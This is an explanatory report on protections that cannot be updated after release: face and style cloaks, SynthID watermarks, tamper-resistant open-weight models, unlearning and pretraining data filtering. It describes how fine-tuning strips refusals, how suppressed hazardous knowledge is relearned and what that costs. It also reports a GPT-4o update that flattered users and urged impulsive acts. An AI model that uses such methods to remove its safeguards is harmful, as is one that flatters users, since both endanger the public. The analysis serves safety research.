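# Safeguards fixed at release: how image cloaking, watermarks, open-weight protections and unlearning fare against later attackers

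## What it means for a safeguard to be fixed at release

A fixed safeguard is a protection that its maker applies once, before release, and cannot update on copies that other people already have. The release may be a photograph, AI-generated text or video, or an AI model. Attackers try to defeat the safeguard after release, sometimes years later and with better tools.

A photograph is the simplest case. Suppose that in the summer of 2020 a woman runs her pictures through Fawkes, a free program from academic researchers, before she posts them. Fawkes makes changes that people can hardly see, and a face recognition system that learns from the changed photos associates her with features she does not have. A company then copies the pictures from the web, as Clearview AI does. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found in 2021 that Clearview had amassed more than three billion images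 of faces. Clearview's software turns each face into a list of numbers, compares the stored lists with that of any new photo a customer uploads, and returns the matches with links to the pages they came from. At first, a security-camera image of the woman matches nothing. But the company keeps her pictures, and some years later it runs them through a better recognition model. The next camera image of her brings up her name. She can cloak future pictures differently, but she cannot change the copies the company already has.

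Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested this sequence on real tools in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. A recognition model released only eight months after Fawkes already identified people despite the cloak. The developers of Fawkes had meanwhile released a stronger version, and one recognition model that it targeted had an error rate of 100% against it. But when half of a person's pictures carried the old cloak and half the new one, the same model's error rate was only 6%. People had downloaded Fawkes 500,000 times by the month of the upgrade, and the upgrade could not protect pictures they had already posted.

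### Models, weights and releases

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, rather than from instructions that someone wrote. gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI published in August 2025, has 117 billion parameters. It fits on a single H100, a data-centre processor, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page.

Developers set a model's weights by training it on many examples. After each batch, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to bring the output closer to what the developers want. A language model gets most of its knowledge from a long first run called pre-training. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. For ChatGPT, OpenAI fine-tunes a pre-trained model on good answers written by people or other models, then adds reinforcement learning, in which the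 model produces answers, software scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. A fine-tuning step is one update of the weights on one batch of further data, and it is the usual unit for measuring how much tampering a safeguard resists.

A model is hosted, or closed-weight, if its developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets people send requests over the internet. The developer can instead publish the weights as a file. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* defines such open-weight models as systems whose parameters anyone can freely download and adapt. A person who downloads the file needs no further permission or help from the developer to run, copy or fine-tune the model.

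### Four families of fixed safeguard

Image cloaking is for people who want to share a picture without letting a model learn from it. Some cloaks protect a face, others an artist's style. They work because models rely on faint pixel patterns that people overlook, so a change too slight to bother a viewer can substantially change how a model represents the picture. The maker of a cloak seldom knows which model a scraper will use, so they usually compute the change using available models and hope it also works on others.

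A watermark helps someone establish later where a piece of content came from. An encoder hides a signal in the content, and a detector looks for it. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Google uses to mark all its AI-generated imagery, whose encoder and detector are both neural networks. The signal should stay invisible and survive cropping, compression and phone filters. These aims conflict because a stronger signal is easier to detect but also easier to see. An attacker may want to remove a watermark, or to forge one so that an incriminating picture appears to come from someone else.

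Open-weight safeguards are meant to stop a published model from giving dangerous help even though the user controls the computer it runs on. Companies that host their models rely heavily on filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who has the weights can trivially switch such filters off. The protection therefore has to be in the weights. A developer can train the model to refuse, use special training to make the refusal survive later modification, or use data filtering, which removes unwanted material from the training data before the model learns it.

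Machine unlearning is for a model that has already learned something its developer wants removed, such as a person's records or knowledge useful for making weapons. The developer changes the weights until the model behaves as if it had never been trained on that material. This family overlaps with the previous one, because developers also use unlearning to prepare a model for open release. Its particular difficulty is that a model may stop giving an answer but still contain what it needs to produce one. A little further training can then bring the knowledge back, which researchers call relearning.

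| Family | What is fixed | Who holds the copies | What the attacker wants | What counts as a break | What the maker can still change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image cloaking | The altered pixels of every posted picture | Anyone who saved or scraped the picture | A model that knows the face or can imitate the style | The model identifies the person in new, unaltered photos, or reproduces the style, despite the cloak | The tool, for pictures that nobody has posted yet |
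| Watermarks | The signal in items already in circulation | Anyone who saved or reposted the item | An item without a detectable mark, or a false mark on other content | The detector misses a marked item that is still usable, or accepts a forgery | The detector, and the marks in future items |
| Open-weight safeguards | The published weights, with whatever refusals and gaps in knowledge they contain | Everyone who downloaded the file | Help that the developer tried to rule out | The model gives that help after an affordable amount of tampering and remains generally capable | The next release, but nothing in existing copies |
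| Machine unlearning | The weights as the last round of unlearning left them | Downloaders, if the developer published the weights; otherwise only the developer | The supposedly removed data or knowledge | The knowledge returns, for example through relearning | Everything while the model is hosted; nothing in downloaded copies |

### How the release makes a safeguard fixed

The last row of the table gives two answers for one technique because whether a safeguard is fixed depends on how its maker releases the thing it protects. OpenAI has released models both ways. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day, a Friday. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive acts. By Sunday OpenAI had seen the problem.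 It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users did not have to do anything, because the only copy they could reach was OpenAI's.

gpt-oss-120b went out that August as a file. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) the company acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past their refusals, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. Casper and colleagues put the downloads of gpt-oss-120b at over three million a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. OpenAI could stop offering the file and those copies would go on working. With no chance of repair afterwards, OpenAI moved some of the work forward: it fine-tuned the model adversarially itself before release, and concluded that even then the model did not reach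 the company's "High" threshold for biological, chemical or cyber risk. That was a finding about the fine-tuning methods of 2025. If a better method turns up, OpenAI can revise the finding but not the release.

Unlearning can also be a continuing service. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) treats it as an open-ended process in which requests to add or delete records keep arriving and the current data reflect every request so far. A company with a hosted model could work this way for years, but once it publishes the weights, it can't apply later requests to the copies already released.

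*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) studies defences that do get repaired, using a contest in rounds (in a Stackelberg model, one side commits first and the other responds). Write D<sub>t</sub> for the set of attacks that the system withstands in round t, and X<sub>t</sub> for the set of possible attacks, which may grow but never shrinks. The paper assumes that the defender repairs every reported weakness by the next round, so that D<sub>t+1</sub> includes the reported attack, and that no earlier protection is lost, so that D<sub>t</sub> ⊆ D<sub>t+1</sub>. For a posted photo or a downloaded model, D<sub>t</sub> stays as it was on the day of release. The second assumption therefore holds trivially, but the first fails, because reported weaknesses are never repaired while new attacks are added to X<sub>t</sub>.

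A watermark is only partly fixed at release, because its maker can keep the detector. The notation in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protections for pictures by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), shows how this differs from a cloak. The owner of a picture x publishes an altered version T(x), which must stay close to the original. Somebody else then manipulates the copy in some way g, perhaps only by compressing it, and feeds it to a system F to obtain an output y, such as a name. A cloak works if F(g(T(x))) ≠ y. The owner has to choose T first and has no control over g or F. A watermark works if V(g(T(x))) = 1, where V is the detector.

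Gowal and colleagues explain that a company with marks all over the internet needs strict versions of its encoder, because its detector must still find the marks left by every earlier version. The company can update the detector continuously to answer new attacks, so they give more weight to threats that only the encoder can address. In October 2025 they counted over ten billion marked images and video frames. A year later Google put the number of items carrying SynthID at more than 180 billion, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026), though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of content. No one can strengthen the signal in items that are already marked. A better detector may pick up a faint or distorted mark, but it cannot find one that an edit has completely removed.

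Google can adjust its watermark detector only as long as it runs the detector itself. Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* that Google was opening a detection platform to everyone, and Rijo (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that the platform bars bulk queries. Gowal and colleagues recommend query limits, among other security measures, and Google can tighten its limits at any time. If Google had published the detector as a file instead, attackers could have run it as often as they liked, and Google could not have recalled it.

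The owner of a cloaked photo keeps no such component. The remaining remedy is legal, since a regulator can try to make whoever holds the copies delete them. Clearview is contesting a fine from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, and argues that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

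### Adaptive, oblivious and retroactive attacks

An adaptive attacker knows about the safeguard and chooses a method to defeat it. A face recognition company can easily learn how a cloak works, because it can download the same public tool that users do. An oblivious attacker doesn't know about the safeguard and uses newer general-purpose models. The company in the opening example was oblivious if it upgraded its software only to improve accuracy. Something similar happens with language models. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which benign fine-tuning, not meant to remove a safeguard, brought out harmful behaviour.

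A retroactive attack applies a method found later to copies collected earlier. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues model this sequence as a game in rounds. The term refers only to timing, so both adaptive and oblivious attackers can carry one out. The attacker only needs to have kept the copies. Someone with a folder of photos scraped in 2020, or a model file downloaded in 2025, can try each new method on it as it appears. A hosted model is largely protected because outsiders never had the weights to store, and an attack on last year's version is of little use once the company has replaced it.

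Zhang and colleagues grade image protections by the kind of test they have survived. The lowest grade is a test against one unchanging system, the next is routine handling such as compression and resizing, and the highest is a countermeasure by someone who knows the protection. They found that researchers had validated most protections mainly against static or weakly adaptive opponents, and that claims fail most often at the highest grade. Even a protection that passes the highest grade has been tested only against the countermeasures that existed at the time.

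In this report, a fixed safeguard is forward-secure if it stays effective, without updates, against methods and models that did not exist at release. The term resembles forward secrecy in cryptography, which is a narrower, exactly defined property. Testing at release cannot establish that a safeguard is forward-secure, because testers can try only the methods that exist at the time. How long a safeguard must last depends on what it protects, and faces need protection for a long time. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite evidence that a system trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognise the same person at 30. A cloak from 2020 would therefore have to withstand every recognition model built up to 2030, and probably for some years after that.

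## The case that whoever commits first loses

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that no cloak can reliably protect a face against future recognition models, because the user chooses the cloak before the company chooses how to train its model. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to tools meant to protect an artist's style. The security researchers Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr worked on both papers. In their view, better engineering would not solve the problem, because the user would still have to commit first.

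### The static game and the dynamic game

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe two versions of a game between user and company. They call the user the "attacker" and the company the "defender", because tampering with the data that a model learns from is known as a poisoning attack. They admit that the names are odd, since it is the company that invades the user's privacy. The names are reversed in the following account of the static game, so the company is the attacker and the cloak is the safeguard.

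1. The user takes a set of pictures X and publishes cloaked versions X′.
2. The company collects X′, with the user's name y attached, and trains a recognition model f on these and other people's pictures.
3. The company gives the model a new, unaltered picture x of the user, such as a frame from a security camera.
4. The user wins if f(x) ≠ y and the cloaked pictures still look like the originals.

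The game ends after the company trains its model once, so a cloak that wins has beaten only that model. In practice, users keep posting pictures, and companies keep collecting them and retraining.

In each round i of the dynamic game, the user posts a new batch of pictures, using whatever cloak seems best at the time. The company adds the batch to its store S<sub>i</sub>, which still holds everything from earlier rounds. It then trains a model and tests it on new, unaltered pictures of the user. Both sides may change their methods between rounds, but the user cannot alter pictures already in the store.

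Suppose that in round i the company finds a training method that works despite all the cloaks the user had applied by some earlier round j. It can then train on S<sub>j</sub> alone and ignore every picture it has collected since. For example, if the user relied on one tool until 2022 and the company finds a way past that tool in 2024, it needs only the pictures from 2022 and before. A better cloak in 2025 doesn't help the user, because the company doesn't need to train on pictures that carry it. The company can keep recognizing the user until their face has changed too much for the old pictures to match.

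### Why there is no arms race

Once a company gets past a user's cloak, a better cloak can protect only future pictures, which the company does not need. This rules out the arms race that people who built cloaks had hoped for, in which each new way past a cloak would prompt a better one, because an arms race requires that both sides can recover from a defeat. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues work through one short exchange, in which users coordinate their cloaks to get past a particular recognition system and the company then adjusts the system. The users lose even that exchange, because they have to choose their cloaks before the company responds.

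The company also has the easier task, because its model only has to resist the cloak on the old pictures, not every possible cloak, and it can try as often as it likes. Wenger, Shan and two colleagues, who all helped create Fawkes, make the same point in *SoK*, a survey of tools against face recognition. They write that a company wins just as surely if it succeeds after a year as after a month. They found no existing tool that gave strong protection against recognition systems that keep changing.

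If, hypothetically, each year's new methods had a 10% chance of defeating a given cloak, independently of other years, the cloak would have a 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 35% chance of lasting ten years. With a 1% yearly chance of defeat, it would have about a 90% chance. Committing first exposes the user to each year's risk with no way to reduce it, but does not by itself guarantee that the cloak will fail. The size of the yearly risk depends on how fast recognition models improve.

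Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful about protections of this kind, because cloaks exploit a weakness that a decade of new designs has not removed from models trained in the usual way. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues agree that newer models still have the weakness, but they don't think it helps pictures that are already online. Carlini (2022), in *A Last-Minute Keynote Talk for DLS*, expressed the difficulty through the order of two logical quantifiers. For every model F there is some alteration δ that fools it (∀F ∃δ), but a cloak needs a single alteration that fools every model (∃δ ∀F), including models built after the picture went online. As long as the weakness persists, researchers can design a new cloak for each new model, but only for pictures not yet posted.

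Even a cloak that worked against every future model would come too late for most people. A company can match new photos against pictures that users posted before the first cloaking tools appeared, and one uncloaked picture may be enough. Wenger and colleagues mention a case in which Clearview identified someone from a picture that showed only their faint reflection in a mirror. Friends post pictures too, so even a careful user cannot be sure that no uncloaked picture exists. This objection is weaker for a child who has never appeared online, or for a painting that an artist has not yet finished.

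### When the user moves second

Cloaks borrow their technique from evasion attacks, where the order of moves is reversed. In an evasion attack, a person changes the model's input at the moment of recognition, for instance by wearing specially patterned glasses or make-up. The company is at a disadvantage because it has already trained its model, and the person can choose a disguise to suit it. According to Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, the designers of cloaks implicitly assumed that alterations that fool today's models would also fool later ones. An evader doesn't need that assumption, because the disguise has to work only once.

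But the evader's advantage may not last. Wenger and colleagues point out that operators often add the pictures they search with to their databases, as US border authorities do with photographs of foreign travellers. If the operator later learns whose face it is, a picture that evaded one match becomes another old picture of that person in the database.

A user might instead try to keep the workings of the cloak secret. The company can study a public cloaking tool, but the user cannot study the company's model and will probably never learn whether the cloak worked. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that a tool could add a secret random element for each user, so that learning to defeat one person's cloak would not help a company defeat another's. Existing tools did not do this, and the researchers called designing one that did an open problem.

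Such a secret might stop an adaptive attacker but not an oblivious one, because a new model that happens to rely less on the pixel patterns the cloak disturbs will recognise the user whatever the secret was.

### What the argument assumes

A defender who commits first loses only if someone keeps a copy, still wants what the safeguard protects, and eventually has a method that defeats it. These conditions hold to different degrees for the four types of safeguard.

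Copies of cloaked pictures survive in scrapers' databases and, according to Hönig and colleagues, in internet archives. An artist who swaps a picture on their own site for a better-protected version does not replace the archived copy. The persistence of old copies is even clearer for open-weight models, which people download to keep. Watermarked items also stay in circulation. Unlearned models persist in this way only if the developer publishes the weights, since the developer of a hosted model can respond to a successful attack and so moves second.

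A face is the clearest example of something that stays valuable to attackers, and Wenger and colleagues list its permanence among the main obstacles to designing protections. An artist's style may develop, but a model trained on the old pictures can still imitate the old style, which may be the one that sells. Knowledge useful for making weapons also stays dangerous for years, whether a developer tried to make the model unlearn it or trained the model to withhold it. But an attacker gains less by extracting it from an old model if a newer one gives the same help freely.

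Watermarks vary more in how long they need to last. If someone fabricates a video of a candidate a week before an election, the watermark matters mostly until the vote, and an attacker who learns to remove it a year later gains little. A watermark must last much longer if it has to serve as evidence in a lawsuit or keep generated pictures out of future training data.

Image cloaking depends most heavily on models not changing. To test whether alterations keep working, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered ordinary photographs to fool four image classifiers that were among the best in 2015. Those classifiers had included the right answer among their top five guesses 93% of the time, but they never did on the altered pictures. A model from October 2020 did so 86% of the time on the same altered pictures. Progress was uneven, and all four models they tried from 2019 did worse than the best one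 from 2018. That unevenness does little to protect the user, because the company can pick whichever model works.

Progress affects open-weight safeguards differently. A newer model does not remove the safeguards on an older one, so an attacker who merely waits will probably get a replacement for the old model rather than a way to break its safeguards. Breaking them requires better methods of tampering with the weights. The same is true of unlearning in a published model. Progress can help both attackers and defenders of watermarks, because editing tools and detectors both improve.

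### False confidence and the turn to law

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also argue that a cloak can do harm. Someone who has kept their face off the internet may hear of a free tool that is supposed to make posting safe, start to post, and end up with less privacy than if the tool had never existed. Hönig and colleagues argue that artists may likewise publish work they would otherwise have held back. They consider the existing tools broken from the first day, because simple methods that were already available defeated them. A cloak may even draw attention to its user. A company that has studied a tool can tell which pictures carry its cloak, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that police might single out people who had tried to hide.

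The harm from false confidence depends on how many people change their behaviour, which Radiya-Dixit and colleagues do not estimate. The 500,000 downloads of Fawkes show that many people wanted protection, but not that anyone posted more because of it. Someone who would have posted the same pictures anyway loses little when the cloak fails, apart from the effort and perhaps some unwelcome attention. The argument is therefore a strong reason to tell users plainly how soon a cloak may fail, but its proponents have not supplied the evidence about users needed to justify withholding the tool. The team behind Glaze, a tool that cloaks artists' styles, rejects the idea that imperfect protection is worse than none.

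With open-weight models, the developer may be overconfident. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, warn that the reported strength of protections against harmful fine-tuning may give a false sense of security. Governments could make the same mistake. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini said he would be concerned if someone required developers to use a defence against fine-tuning that does not work.

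Radiya-Dixit and colleagues see no technical solution and conclude that users' only hope is legislation to restrict face recognition. Hönig and colleagues likewise call for other kinds of protection for artists, including non-technical ones. A legislature can act even after pictures have spread, by forbidding companies to use stored pictures whether or not anyone has broken the cloaks on them. But to enforce such a law, a regulator has to know who holds the copies. Wenger and colleagues observed that practically anyone with a powerful laptop and a collection of images could build a recognition system, and that individuals could hardly find out where such systems were in use. Enforcement would be even harder for a published model, because far more people hold copies of one than hold Clearview's database.

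*Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, an ICLR Blogposts commentary on the face recognition paper, reports that the paper's reviewers were reluctant to accept so final a conclusion. The commentary also supports legislation, but describes it as slow and different from one country to the next, and recommends a technical stopgap. For someone who needs protection this year, a cloak that lasts only three years may be better than waiting five years for a law.

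## The case for safeguards that will eventually be broken

The University of Chicago researchers who make Glaze have warned that its protection may not last. In *Glaze*, a 2023 conference presentation, Shan, Cryan and colleagues listed "not future-proof" among the risks they had weighed before release. The team's website tells artists that the tool is not a permanent solution and that a future algorithm may expose pictures it once protected. They released it anyway, in March 2023, hoping to protect artists while slower legal and regulatory efforts took hold. Both the team and its critics look to the law in the long run, but they disagree about what artists should do until legal protection arrives.

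The disagreement became public in 2024, when Hönig and colleagues showed the Glaze team their attacks. The team thanked them, released an update and published a reply. It understood the critics to be saying that nobody should release a protective tool that might later be broken. The team answered that "security is an ongoing battle" and that virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters are very useful although none is guaranteed against future attacks. In the team's experience, most artists already understand that one round of protection will not be enough, and they will update their tools and cloak their pictures again as needed.

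Hönig and colleagues made a narrower claim. They warned that a weak tool can mislead artists into publishing, and argued that developers should be able to give users very high confidence in a tool that the popular press has publicised widely. The warnings on the Glaze website partly address this concern, because artists who read them know that the protection is temporary. But the developers warn only that Glaze may fail one day, whereas the critics believe it may have failed already.

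### Harm that is already happening

In its reply, the Glaze team gives more weight to the harm that artists suffer every day. Anyone with a decent home computer can fine-tune an image model on an artist's pictures and generate new ones in the same style. According to the team, artists lose commissions, find poor imitations online with their own names still attached, and see students give up on art as a career. In their presentation, Shan and colleagues describe the painter Kelly McKernan, who earns money from commissions and prints and posts samples online. LAION-5B, a large public dataset for training image models, included more than 50 of McKernan's paintings. For an artist who sells work this way, keeping new pieces offline would also hide them from customers.

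Asking companies not to use the pictures has not worked well. The same team released a second tool, Nightshade, in January 2024. MediaNama (2024) quoted its developers as saying that companies had disregarded opt-out lists and that nobody could verify or enforce them. *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* (Nanda, 2026) reported that AI scrapers had targeted Cara, the photographer Zhang Jingna's platform for artists, three times that August, although the site carried tags refusing AI use. Even a mediocre cloak can be worth using if the realistic alternative is a tag that scrapers ignore.

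### Deterrence

Nightshade is meant to damage a model rather than just hide an artist's style from it. A model that trains on enough images altered with Nightshade learns false associations. *Meet Nightshade, a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI* (Keegan, 2023) gives the example of someone who asks for a photo of a dog and gets a cat. Ben Zhao, who leads the team, hoped the tool would be a powerful deterrent against disrespecting artists' rights, according to an MIT Technology Review article reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Shawn Shan, the lead student on the project, told Keegan that it could give companies and artists an incentive to work together.

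The argument for these safeguards is that they make scraping pictures more expensive relative to licensing them. A company that scrapes has to pay to find the altered pictures and accept some damage from those it misses. Nightshade's developers described its goal as raising the cost of training on unlicensed data, not breaking models. Zhao told Scientific American that this could theoretically lead companies to pay for rights rather than spend time cleaning scraped data.

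A deterrent of this kind can work even if everyone knows it will eventually fail. A company that wants to train a model this year has to pay this year's cleaning costs, even if someone discovers a cheap method in 2029. Nightshade's developers cautioned that it was unlikely to stay future-proof for long because companies would find ways around it, though according to its own page, as quoted by The American Genius, the tool can evolve.

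The deterrence argument has three weaknesses. Once somebody publishes a cheap automatic way to clean the pictures, the deterrent weakens for every company at once. Companies also have a large stock of pictures from before the tool existed, and Shan accepted that it was too late to protect those. And the threat of a damaged general-purpose model does little to deter a forger who wants to copy one artist and would never have bought a licence.

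Nightshade had been available for two and a half years when scrapers targeted Cara, so it had not stopped scraping. No one has measured how much more scraping there would have been without it, or how many licences companies bought because of it, so deterrence is plausible but unproven.

### Making tampering onerous

Casper and colleagues set a similar goal for open-weight models. They accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and think a practical protection can at best make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Protections have a lot of room to improve, since a few fine-tuning steps can remove ordinary refusal training. A protection that took weeks of skilled work to remove, rather than minutes, would stop many people who might misuse a model on impulse, though probably not a well-funded group.

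How hard a safeguard must be to remove depends on whom the developer wants to stop. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) distinguish between an average-case safety problem, in which an ordinary user might remove a safeguard by accident, and a worst-case security problem, in which the developer wants to stop every adversary. They note that a defence may have some value because it makes attacks harder on average, without improving worst-case security at all. A spam filter is useful even if it misses some messages, since one unwanted message does little harm. A safeguard against help with a biological weapon has to meet the worst-case standard, because one successful attack could be catastrophic.

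Qi and colleagues recommend that developers who cannot promise worst-case security make a limited promise instead, modeled on the ratings given to safes. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating specifies the attacker, the tools and the time, so a buyer can decide whether that is enough.

Some developers of open-weight safeguards already make claims in roughly this form. Tamper Attack Resistance, or TAR, is meant to keep a model from regaining knowledge useful for weapons. Its developers claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps and reported tests against 28 adversaries. Most of these were variations on fine-tuning, and the developers did not consider other ways of changing the weights. Qi and colleagues found that small changes to the tests could defeat the protection even within those limits.

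A fuller certificate would also give the date, the attackers' skill and budget, and what counts as a break. As an invented example, a developer might report that in December 2026 five experienced engineers spent two weeks and $20,000 of computing time fine-tuning a model with publicly known methods. None of them raised its score on a test of hazardous biology above guessing while keeping it useful for other work. The developer would add that nobody had tried deleting some of the model's weights (pruning). A government could use such a statement, but not a bare claim that the model is tamper-resistant.

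However, 15 minutes of resistance is worth paying for mainly because an alarm can bring help in that time. Someone working on a downloaded model sets off no alarm and can take months. A burglar also has to open each safe separately, whereas one person can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with everyone. If the engineers in the example had succeeded and 1,000 people had downloaded their version, the break would have cost $20 per user. Such sharing is already common. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The expense to the most capable person willing to share the result therefore matters much more than the difficulty for a typical user.

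### Updates and the copies already taken

The Glaze team released version 2.1 in response to the 2024 attacks. Hönig and colleagues replied that the update left all previously protected art vulnerable and that attackers could adapt to the new version.

They are right about the old copies, and this undermines the comparison with spam filters. When a company updates a spam filter, the new version protects the same inbox, so the user is harmed only by the spam that got through before the update. Updating a cloak does not change the pictures a forger has already saved.

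Updating a cloak can still help some artists. Hönig and colleagues needed only 18 pictures to imitate each artist in their experiments, so an illustrator who has already posted 50 in their current style gains little from a better cloak on the 51st. A student who has posted three gains much more, as does a painter whose style has changed since the cloak's last version. Cloaking old pictures again also helps against a forger who is new to the artist's site and doesn't think to look for earlier copies in an archive. Many casual forgers probably behave this way, though neither side has counted them.

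Artists have to cloak their work again after every update, and a single image can take hours, according to an artist who spoke to Scientific American. At two hours each, a portfolio of 200 pictures would need 400 hours of computing each time. The Glaze team must also keep working on the tool, and it relies on research grants to pay for the web version, which artists without powerful computers use. In November 2026, Glaze's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, offered version 2.2, with support for new graphics cards as its advertised change, and still listed 2.1 as the release that resisted the 2024 attack. That doesn't show that 2.1 has since failed.

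### What a year of protection is worth

The value of a temporary safeguard depends on how long its user needs it. If that value is spread evenly over the period of need, the share covered is the safeguard's lifetime divided by the length of that period, up to 100%. With invented figures, one year of protection would cover half the value for a style that is commercially current for two years, but only a tenth for a face that stays recognisable for ten.

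Spreading the value evenly over the years is a simplification, and correcting it widens the gap between protecting a style and protecting a face. An illustrator may earn most of the money from a new style early on. If three quarters of it comes in the first year, one year of protection covers 75% of the value, and a forger who succeeds in the second year cannot take back those earnings. For a face, even a tenth is probably too generous, because breaking the cloak later can also expose what the person did while it still worked. A company that defeats the cloak in the second year can search camera footage it stored in the first and find out that the woman in the opening example attended a protest.

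Delay is therefore worth most when the harm consists of losses that soon stop mattering, such as lost sales of a current style or lost votes in next week's election. It is worth much less when the attacker wants a lasting fact, such as someone's identity. Glaze's developers seem to accept this, since four of them wrote Wenger and colleagues' survey, which warns about the permanence of faces. The illustration also assumes that the protection works for a full year. Hönig and colleagues think forgers could have defeated Glaze from the start, in which case T was close to zero for anyone a competent forger chose to copy.

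Dangerous knowledge in an open-weight model does not fit the formula, because the value of a delay depends on how other people use it. A year's delay helps little unless vaccine developers or software maintainers use it to prepare. They already get some warning, since new abilities tend to appear first in hosted models. Casper and colleagues cited estimates that open models were 6 to 12 months behind hosted ones. If that gap shrank to three months, a safeguard that held for three more would double the time to prepare, provided that no other developer released an equally capable model without the safeguard.

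## The case for leaving nothing to recover

Some researchers hope to do more than delay attackers. They think a safeguard lasts only if the dangerous or private content is absent from the release, because content that is merely suppressed will sooner or later be recovered. As *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) puts it, "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated by a downstream user." A developer who publishes a model must still commit to a safeguard before later attacks are known, but those attacks cannot extract knowledge the model does not contain. An attacker would have to add the knowledge, which requires text that contains it.

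### Why suppressed knowledge comes back

A model learns most of what it knows in pre-training, before its developer trains it to refuse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a thin layer on top, which they called a "wrapper".

Suppose a developer trains a model to decline questions about explosives. If the wrapper account is right, most of the computation that used to produce the answers is still in the weights, and the training has only changed whether the model uses it. Someone who fine-tunes the model again needs only a few examples to reverse that small change. If the model had never learned the chemistry, the same few examples would have to teach it the subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford,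 2026) concludes that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it, even with unlearning.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues, who worked at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained language models from scratch with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter first checked each document against a list of key terms, which a language model had drawn up from about 24,000 documents on the unwanted subjects. It kept the documents that contained fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the pre-training documents. A small classifier then examined the rest and could, for instance, keep a page that told readers to cover their coughs but remove one about making a pathogen. The classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

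The researchers used the two-stage filter only in the final training phase, which was shorter and used higher-quality text. It removed 4.96% of documents there. In the main phase, they dropped every document the word list flagged, 8.42% of the total. A stricter version did the same in the final phase and removed 9.36%. The filtering must also have removed a lot of harmless biology. Even the classifier was imprecise. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that at a setting that caught 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

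Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words and word fragments. To measure what the filter had kept out, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version, and filtering did not reduce their general knowledge or common-sense reasoning.

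For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues took the unfiltered model and applied circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes unwanted subjects. This worked about as well as filtering until someone changed the weights. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on biology text for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after training had typically failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models improved but remained well below the unfiltered one, according to a summary by O'Brien (2026), first posted in 2025. Testing stopped at 10,000 steps, so the experiment doesn't show how many more the filtered models would have needed to catch up.

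In another test, which bears more directly on the wrapper account, the researchers fine-tuned the models on general Wikipedia text. This text teaches a model next to nothing about biological threats, so any such knowledge that appeared afterwards must have been in the weights already. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change. This is good evidence that circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge and that filtering had kept most of it out.

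However, the filter had little knowledge to keep out. The researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it reached 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test, so the experiment shows how filtering affects a model that would be weak in biology even without it.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run costs about $50 and that someone with suitable text could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. They treat 305 million tokens as enough for full recovery. O'Brien's summary contradicts this, but even several times as much training would be affordable.

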